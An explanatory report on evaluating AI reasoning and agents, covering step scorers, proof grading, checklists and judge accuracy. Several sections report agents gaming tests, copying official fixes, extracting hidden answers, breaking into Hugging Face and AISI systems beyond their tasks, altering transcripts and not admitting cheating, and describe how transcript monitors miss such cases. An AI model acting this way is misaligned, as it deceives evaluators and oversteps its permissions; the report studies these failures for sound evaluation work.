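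Right answers that follow wrong steps also undermine an automatic way of labelling steps. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, researchers can stop a solution after a given step, let a model finish it many times, and score the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This method infers the quality of a step from outcomes, so if half the right answers on hard problems follow a wrong step, the labels will be wrong too. Math-Shepherd, a step scorer built this way, averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of PRM800K averaged 56.5.

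General language models asked to look for errors did better than either. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 87.9. Two years later, the specialised scorers had improved but still scored below o1-mini. The best model trained in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.8. *GPRM* didn't test any of the leading models of 2026, so it doesn't show how well those find errors.

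Zhang and colleagues also found a reason for step scorers' mistakes. Most scorers see only the steps so far, so they mark an indirect step as an error when a later step would show why the solver took it. A scorer misplaced the first error in 37.6 percent of cases without the later steps and in 15.7 percent with them. An evaluator marking finished solutions already has the later steps, so using them takes little extra work. A system that scores steps while it is still searching for a solution must first generate a continuation of each candidate.

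*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, found that prompted language models tend to report errors that aren't there, while step scorers tend to miss real ones. Not every model fits this pattern, since Llama-3.3-70B missed most of the errors on the hardest ProcessBench problems. An evaluator needs to know a grader's accuracy on correct solutions and on solutions with errors, because F1 combines the two into one score.

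### Why reasoning models learned from answers

Lightman and colleagues' results gave developers a reason to train on step scores, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did not do so for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that, for mathematics, DeepSeek rewarded the model for getting the right final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, whether or not the steps were sound.

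The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training made it more likely to produce solutions like those that scored above the group's average. Each solution's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, then without the reward for format the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

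DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a step scorer, using fixed rules to check its answers in mathematics. This raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek had also tried step scorers and gave three reasons for leaving them out. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are slow to collect. Third, a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the scorer, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek avoided learned answer scorers for mathematics for this third reason as well.

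DeepSeek still found step scorers useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. It objected to the extra computation and reward hacking they caused in training, so its experience isn't evidence against using step scores in evaluation.

Work from 2026 suggests that step feedback helps most when right answers are rare. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on GSM8K. The model got 63.7 percent of answers right when they rewarded steps, compared with 53.8 percent when they rewarded only the answer. A plausible reason is that a weak model often gets every attempt at a problem wrong, but step rewards can still differ between those attempts.

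The step-rewarded model gave better answers, but its reasoning was worse. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22 percent of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40 percent for the answer-rewarded model. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that step rewards improved the reasoning, but these figures suggest the opposite. Their reward counted the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, and the model learned to write long solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves. When steps made up 90 percent of the reward and the answer 10 percent, 60 percent of solutions were well formed and accuracy was 61.1 percent. The sample is small, but it shows why it is important to check what a "step reward" measures, because matching the expected numbers is a much weaker standard than following logically.

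Researchers disagree about how far answer labels can replace step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to mark each step and then predict whether the final answer was right, but rewarded it only for the prediction. The checker did well on ProcessBench after training on only 3,200 solutions, a result that fits what Uesato and colleagues had noticed about their answer scorer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on many step labels was still best at finding the first error, and that one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly.

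### Proofs marked by people

Graders can penalise a contestant for guessing a pattern from small cases if the contest requires a proof that the pattern always holds, but not if it requires only a number. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, before the solutions could enter any training data.

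Four people with experience at the level of national Olympiad teams marked the proofs. Two of them independently marked each problem on a seven-point rubric that gave partial credit for real progress. Each model made four attempts, and the markers read the finished proofs but not the models' private reasoning.

The best model, a May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer. One of these was the original DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 2.0, less than 5 percent of the marks for proofs. It had answered about 75 percent of the 2025 AIME questions correctly, and DeepSeek had calculated that the model's results in two answer-only contests would have qualified a student for the USA Olympiad.

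Part of that drop comes from harder problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for proofs. The models' mistakes are more informative. The most common were failures of logic, such as unjustified leaps or crucial steps dismissed as trivial. Models checked a few small cases and asserted the general rule. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards one clearly marked answer. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

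Using models instead of human markers would have hidden these results. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the rubric, a correct solution and an example of marking. One, o3-mini, gave QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, whereas the human markers had given them 1.2. Another, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

These scores are for models available in the first half of 2025. The May update of DeepSeek-R1 earned about six times as many points as the January original, so the scores don't show what later systems can do.

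### Proofs checked by machine

A program can also check a proof, if the author writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Every line must follow from earlier lines by a stated rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a tiny example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

1. Assume A.
2. Assume B.
3. A holds, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, from lines 2 and 3.

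The checker rejects any line whose rule doesn't apply. This settles the question on which Uesato and colleagues' raters often disagreed, and the checker rejects gaps however confident the wording. But Petrov and colleagues point out that it can also reject a mostly correct proof over a small slip, where a person would give partial credit. People must also confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

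Checking a proof is the extreme case of judging steps, but it can still leave out much of the process. The steps in a proof are part of the finished product, not a record of how the system found it, just as the steps in a model's written solution need not show how it reached its answer. The checker gives the same verdict whether the system succeeded on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, and whether or not an expert suggested the key idea. An evaluator who wants to predict how the system will do on the next problem needs this information and has to get it from logs or the developer.

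A checker also can't assess whether a proof gives proper credit. The proof may rely on earlier work by people its author never mentions, and adding their names would not change any line the checker verifies.

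## When a passed test does not show that the task was done

Agents rarely face a check as strict as Lean's. The usual check for coding agents is automatic tests, which run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, credits a fix if the tests pass. One of these bugs triggered an assertion, a line that halts the program when something is wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead of fixing the bug, and the tests passed.

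### Cheating, mistakes and unexpected solutions

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations and found passed tests that did not show the task was done. Hamin and Edelman's account of the search defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task actually works, in a way that invalidates the measurement. This definition describes reward hacking in an evaluation, and it applies regardless of what the model understood. CAISI treats an unintended solution as a problem whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

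Hamin and Edelman distinguish "grader gaming", such as disabling the assertion, from "solution contamination", in which the model obtains an answer it shouldn't have. For example, GPT-5 found published walkthroughs of the hacking puzzles it was supposed to solve.

A model can also pass by mistake, when it tries to fix the fault but writes an incorrect fix that the tests don't catch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) searched for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and found one for 28.5 percent of the tasks. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models scored about 14 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult. Weak tests probably explain some of that gap, although the tasks could also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

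An unexpected solution may be legitimate. CAISI used to tell models in one security benchmark not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw. It then noticed that this ruled out downloading the program's source code, which human researchers often do. The new rule, given in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, allows it. Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

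Evaluators also disagree about how much evidence of intent they need before they call something cheating, so a cheating rate is hard to interpret without the definition used. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They call it a "violation" only if the trajectory shows how the agent got round the task, that it chose to, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit only when the agent's commands show its purpose, but it includes attempts that failed or that the agent later undid. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ on whether to count such attempts.

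### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

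- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours).
- If METR drops them, it is about 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four end in cheating. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if those runs are dropped and 70 percent if they count as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent, so the way cheating is counted can put the horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks.

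METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure penalises the model on an unknown number of tasks that it might have completed honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a figure far outside the range that the tasks can measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

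Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. If the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, dropping those runs would also make it look better than it is. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR having found the cheating, because any successful cheating it missed still counts as success.

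METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This evidence is weaker than a measurement by METR would be, especially since agents cheat on other benchmarks too.

### Reviewing trajectories

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs an agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change any scores before METR calculates the result. The evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

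CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the automatic part in more detail. Three language models read each trajectory, along with its original score and the intended solution. Their rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes an "other" category. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, so ratings of 8, 6 and 2 would be enough. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

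CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flag too much, since people can discard a false alarm but may never look at an unflagged run. This can leave people with many false alarms to check. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an automatic search for leaked answers produced 348 flags across seven tasks, and human readers rejected all of them. The search had flagged the phrase "ground truth", which agents were using for test cases they had made up.

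Human reviewers don't always agree either. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them (87 percent). But most of the runs fell into one category, so raters who guessed in the same proportions would have agreed about 83 percent of the time. The same person was harsher in every disagreement, which suggests that the two applied different standards. The team's automatic judges matched the people in all 31 cases where the two people had chosen the same label out of three (legitimate, unearned or violation), though these were presumably the easier cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, likewise found a model judge highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases.

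Reading trajectories can also show that a score is too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* highlights runs where a model refused the task or had trouble with its tools. Counting these as ordinary failures would understate what the model can do.

### Audits of popular benchmarks

CAISI's 2025 search of evaluation logs found little successful cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up the fix in 0.1 percent of the logs and gamed the tests in 0.2 percent. The highest rate was 4.8 percent, on CAISI's own version of a security benchmark. These rates are lower bounds, and failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

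Audits of newer models found far more. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63 percent of its successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Jain's employer, Cursor, sells a competing coding model, but it also ran a test that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the logs. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked the projects' histories and restricted internet access.

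Luo and colleagues, at Scale AI, reviewed 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro they compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of the models in each comparison had passed:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
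| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts here if any passing attempt at it involved a violation, and the models did not all run under the same conditions. The newest models also passed fewer tasks. This could make them look more honest than they are, because a model that stops cheating on a task it can't otherwise solve no longer passes it, and only passing attempts count. This explains only a little of the fall in violations for Claude. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4.

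A model's violation rate also depends on the opportunities the benchmark offers. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 68 percent on SWE-bench Pro but 13 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Many of the violations on SWE-bench Pro involved project histories that still contained the official fix. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to an answer can leave another open, so after each repair they ran new attempts and reviewed any passes. In their three case studies, no attempt they evaluated against the final repairs reached the protected answers.

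More capable models don't always cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) found mixed results across several studies. It also reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80 percent of runs, and cheated just as often when the prompt included "Please do not cheat."

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no clear trend between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, whereas Luo and colleagues looked only at runs that passed.

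Sometimes the model isn't responsible. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and either can bring in the answer. The team behind Terminal-Bench calls it reward hacking when a model exploits a loophole, and cheating when the people who submit an agent alter the benchmark or supply information about particular tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* names several cases:

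- OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and later apologised.
- QuantFlow uploaded the test files along with its agent, which it described as an accident.
- ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it copied a solution from the internet into that file.

Terminal-Bench removed the first two agents from the leaderboard and set ForgeCode's affected scores to 0. None of these passes is good evidence of a model's ability. If the software gives a model the answer, the pass also isn't evidence that the model tends to cheat.

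### Code that passes but isn't ready to use

An agent can work honestly, pass every test and still produce code that the project's maintainers would send back. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

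Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, compared with 42 minutes for all 15. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used 296 fixes written by five models for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects decided whether they would accept each fix, without being told who or what had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with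 34 percent of its fixes accepted would score 50 percent.

Without this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 35 points below the rate from the automatic tests. Even with it, the average gap was 24 points, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some of these were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

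METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually get to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

The maintainers read the finished code and not the trajectory, so their review is still outcome evaluation, though it checks more than the tests do. It would not catch an agent that copied the official fix, because the copied code would be good. In the 2025 study, METR excluded several runs after discovering that the agent had copied the fix.

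### What the Hugging Face records revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared with one another.

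The investigators concluded that the agents behind the break-in mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the benchmark, and were already confident of this. They also believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended method, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Guarding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed their main motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have weakened it.

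Much of the evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning, which can be unreliable, as a later section explains. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had altered. The alterations the investigators saw were small tests, but their automatic search missed some, and they couldn't rule out larger ones.

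### Cheating that reviewers don't recognise

Even with an accurate record, reviewers may overlook a kind of cheating they have never seen. AISI measured how often its automatic monitor missed examples of cheating that people had already identified, but this can't show how often it misses kinds that nobody has noticed. For this reason, AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

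Some reward hacking cannot be detected from any single trajectory. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to act as customer service agents and send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model could improve its ratings by sending the link less often to angry customers. Because a model could also omit a link by mistake, the researchers compared how often each model omitted it for angry and for friendly customers.

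Comparisons like this partly answer the objection, because they can expose cheating even if nobody recognises it in a transcript. In the same study, some programming problems included a test with a wrong expected result, so a solution that passed every test must have gamed them, however ordinary the code looked. Similarly, Cursor blocked access to the answers in its experiment, and the drop in scores that followed was evidence of copying. CAISI's reviewers can also flag any solution that differs from the intended one. This may catch an unfamiliar trick, but it also flags legitimate solutions that the evaluator hadn't thought of.

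The evaluator still has to suspect where the weakness is. Cursor could block the project histories because it knew that they contained the fixes. In one serious case, AISI learned from a security alert that a model had tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. AISI had accidentally made that task impossible, so a pass would have looked suspicious anyway. If the task had been solvable and the attempt had not set off an alert, AISI would have had to find the attempt in the trajectory.

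## Checklists and subgoals for rating an agent's work

A reviewer who searches a trajectory for cheating is looking for one kind of fault. Some evaluators instead give every run a process rating, a score for how the agent did the work. They use this term for three different things, which an agent that handles refunds for a shop can illustrate:

- Compliance is whether the agent followed a prescribed procedure, such as checking the customer's identity before paying.
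- Progress is how many intermediate goals it reached, such as finding the order, working out the amount and issuing the refund.
- Step quality is how sensible each step was given what the agent knew, such as searching by email address after the order number failed.

An agent that skips the identity check can still get full marks for progress. Progress ratings are close to outcome evaluation because each intermediate goal is a small outcome, and a rater can often confirm that the agent reached the goal without knowing how the agent got there.

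### Compliance checklists

Gritta and colleagues, whose Formula 1 question appeared earlier, wrote checklists totaling 133 yes-or-no questions for 20 research tasks. Fifteen of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to research. The team wrote the other five because some GAIA answers had leaked onto the internet. A model judge reads the agent's whole trajectory, including the tool calls, and answers each checklist question. The unweighted score is the percentage of "yes" answers, and the weighted score deducts more for skipped steps that the team considered risky to omit.

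The weights largely explain why GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 on the Formula 1 task with a wrong answer, while GPT-4.1 scored 84 with the right one. GPT-4.1's only miss, the code interpreter, accounted for about 16 percent of the total weight. GPT-4.1-mini lost only about 3 points for its mistake over the drivers. With equal weights, each would have scored 92 for missing one item in twelve.

Gritta and colleagues deliberately penalised skipped tools more than faulty reasoning and leave the choice of weights to experts in each field. Someone who cares more about reasoning would choose different weights and could reverse the ranking of the two agents.

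The checklist also mixes two kinds of rating. Nine of its twelve questions are about whether the agent used a certain kind of tool. The other three measure progress, based on whether the agent named the right race, the right next race and the right drivers.

On the 15 GAIA tasks, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 70 for weighted compliance and o3-mini averaged 44, but o3-mini got six answers right and GPT-4.1-mini got five. On the five new tasks, GPT-4.1-mini got three right and o3-mini got two. There are too few tasks to tell whether higher compliance goes with higher accuracy. A later section covers what process ratings predict.

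### Progress through subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates the progress of agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The older OSWorld benchmark uses a program to check what the agent has produced by the end, so an agent that fails at the first stage of a long task gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth.

OSWorld-Pro divides its 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. The agent must complete the earlier subgoals in a task before it can move on. In one task, the agent has to prepare a quarterly business review. The subgoals include creating a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, adding totals with formulas, inserting a bar chart and writing a report with a table of contents. A rater could check most of these by opening the files, without watching the agent work.

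For each step of a trajectory, the annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether that subgoal was feasible. If the subgoal was feasible, they also recorded whether the step made progress toward it and whether the step completed it. The work took more than 5,000 hours and produced 67,264 labels.

The headline score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so it gives no credit for partial progress. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 77.7 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 305 tasks. Claude Opus 5 had scored 83.4 percent on OSWorld, and MiniMax M3 fell from 75.2 percent on OSWorld to 28.9 percent. The new tasks are harder because they need 3.45 applications on average instead of 1.34, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. The drops therefore don't show that OSWorld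 had been passing agents with bad methods.

The subgoals show how far the failed runs got. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8 percent of the tasks, slightly fewer than Opus 4.8, but it completed 93.1 percent of the feasible subgoals, compared with 86.7 percent for Opus 4.8. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Sol would have missed about 27 percent of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus 4.8 about 60 percent. Someone willing to finish a partly completed job might therefore prefer Sol.

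However, Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as completed if any step completed it. An agent could insert the bar chart, delete it by accident and still get credit. A check of the final file would show that the chart is missing.

The labels for individual steps show more about how the agents worked. Claude Sonnet 5 took 9.9 steps per completed subgoal and GPT-5.6 Sol took 4.9. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Some subgoals were impossible, for example because a menu lacked the required option. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on these and Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

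### Agreement beyond chance

All these figures depend on the labels, so it matters whether two people would label a step in the same way. The percentage of steps on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each say "yes" to 90 steps out of 100, and agree on 90 steps:

| | Rater B says yes | Rater B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A says yes** | 85 | 5 |
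| **Rater A says no** | 5 | 5 |

If both had answered at random, saying "yes" 90 percent of the time, they would have agreed on 82 percent of the steps:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above this level with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44, because the raters agreed on just 5 of the 15 steps that at least one of them had marked "no". If each rater had marked "yes" on half the steps, 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The two people at Scale AI who agreed on 87 percent of their labels for earned and unearned passes had a kappa of roughly 0.25.

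For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues compared the annotators' labels with a reviewer's independent labels. Kappa was high for all four judgments, at 0.987 for which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.940 for completion, 0.869 for progress and 0.847 for feasibility. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3 percent of cases, so chance alone would produce about 74 percent agreement on feasibility. A kappa of 0.847 means the annotators and reviewer agreed about 96 percent of the time. However, kappa can't reveal mistakes that both raters make, and these raters followed the same guidelines.

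### How accurate model judges are

People took 5 to 20 hours to label each task, so Wang and colleagues used a model judge to score the agents. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a person on each type of label. The scores are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of true cases a rater finds with the share of the rater's claims that are correct. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the possible answers, so a rater can't do well by always giving the most common one.

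| Label | Person | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as a person at recognising a completed subgoal, which is a small outcome. It was much worse at judging whether a step helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. For example, people could disagree about whether an edit that adds a function but introduces a bug counts as progress. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because two people usually gave the same answer.

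The judge was too optimistic about feasibility. It marked subgoals as infeasible 5.1 percent of the time, a third as often as people did, so it can have found at most about a third of the infeasible cases. Letting it reason for longer made this worse, since it marked 9.7 percent as infeasible without any reasoning. The headline score avoids this problem by using people's judgements of feasibility.

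A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions and what it is shown. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and planted one fault in each copy. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply to the customer stayed the same. One such fault was issuing a refund without checking the customer's eligibility.

A model with 14 billion parameters, given only the request and the reply, flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text was identical in both cases. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, it caught only 9 of the 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise. A smaller model's verdicts were useless because it flagged every correct run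 as well as 99 percent of all the faults.

The planted faults were simpler than many real ones, and both models were small, so these rates don't show how accurate the best current judges are.

Judges can also be too generous. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark of the values that agents' behaviour reflects, compared a model judge with three psychologists on 100 trajectories. The judge gave the same score as the psychologists on 91.8 percent of 1,080 rubric items. When they differed, the judge most often gave full marks for a criterion that the psychologists considered only partly met. Statistical models can adjust for a consistently lenient or harsh rater, as a later section explains.

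### Scales anchored in behaviour

The quality of a step varies by degree, so a yes-or-no checklist doesn't suit it well. With a plain scale from 1 to 5, each rater decides what a 3 means, whereas a behaviourally anchored scale describes the observable behaviour that belongs at each level.

The psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced these scales for staff appraisal in 1963. To build one, people who know the job collect examples of good and bad work and sort them into aspects of performance. A group of experts then sorts the examples again, and the developers drop any that the experts place inconsistently. The experts also rate how effective each behaviour is. The developers keep the behaviours on which the experts' ratings are close and use them to mark the levels of the scale.

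The descriptions are meant to reduce well-known rating errors. *Integrating behavioral assessment in instructional design for competency-based medical education* describes three of them. In the halo effect, one good or bad observation affects several ratings. Raters may also avoid both ends of the scale, or judge a person by comparison with the last person they rated.

Research cited in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, found that verbal descriptions made ratings more reliable and more valid than numbers alone. The benefit can be small. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* (1974), pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rated nurses on Smith and Kendall's scale and on a simpler numerical one. With Smith and Kendall's scale, the raters agreed only slightly more and were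 only slightly more confident in their ratings. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded in a 1975 review that the scale's main strength might come from working out which aspects of performance to rate, rather than from the descriptions.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for agents, although it cites no work on staff appraisal. A model judge rates each turn of a trajectory on goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and verification of results, with five described levels for each. In one task, the agent must reconcile sales records from three files. It gets the top rating for efficiency if it reads all three files in a single call, and the bottom rating if it reads a file line by line with separate calls. It gets the top rating for verification if it checks that the matched and unmatched records add up to the total.

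The score for each turn runs from 0 to 1:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information use + 0.2 × verification)

One agent had to find a university paper and calculate the volume of a bag of fish. On its third turn it opened an irrelevant page, and the judge gave it 0.3 for goal alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for information use and 0.5 for verification:

0.3 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.066

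The other five turns scored between 0.63 and 0.94. The average over all six was 0.662, just above the 0.60 needed to pass on process. The agent's answer was also right.

That third turn's verification score of 0.5 was the default for turns before the last, and every such turn in this run received it. Wu and colleagues report that verification is the weakest aspect for every model. If the judge did the same in other runs, part of that apparent weakness comes from the scoring.

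Three people rated 50 turns to check the judge. Kappa was 0.851 between the judge and the people's average, and 0.874 among the people. This is strong agreement, but on a small sample. The judge's instructions also include a warning that the four aspects rarely all deserve the same score. This is meant to prevent the halo effect, but it could lead the judge to give different scores when a turn deserves four equal ones.

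Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 of the 320 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 generated the rest for people to review. The model also served as the judge, and it had the highest average process score of the 20 models compared on the tasks without images or video. When Wu and colleagues tried four different judges, the scores had an average correlation of 0.81. The judges therefore largely agreed on which runs were better, but one of them could still favour its own work.

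### When there is more than one good route

A list of expected steps can penalise an agent that does the task well in another way. One task used by Gritta and colleagues concerns a pet fish made popular by the film *Finding Nemo*, and one question on its checklist is whether the agent searched for the fish's name. An agent that skips the search because it already knows the fish is a clownfish loses the point. Another question requires the agent to have read the page at one exact web address, so an agent that finds the same information elsewhere also loses a point.

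Mohammadi tried a rule that required the support agent's tools to appear in a set order. It caught all 50 runs with the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the correct runs, but those runs all came from the same script. On runs by a real agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 that a more flexible checker had passed. Some of the 27 may have contained real faults, because the flexible checker could not detect two of the six types of planted fault.

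The objection doesn't apply to steps that matter for their own sake, such as the identity check before a refund. In research tasks, though, the prescribed route is often just the one the checklist's author thought of.

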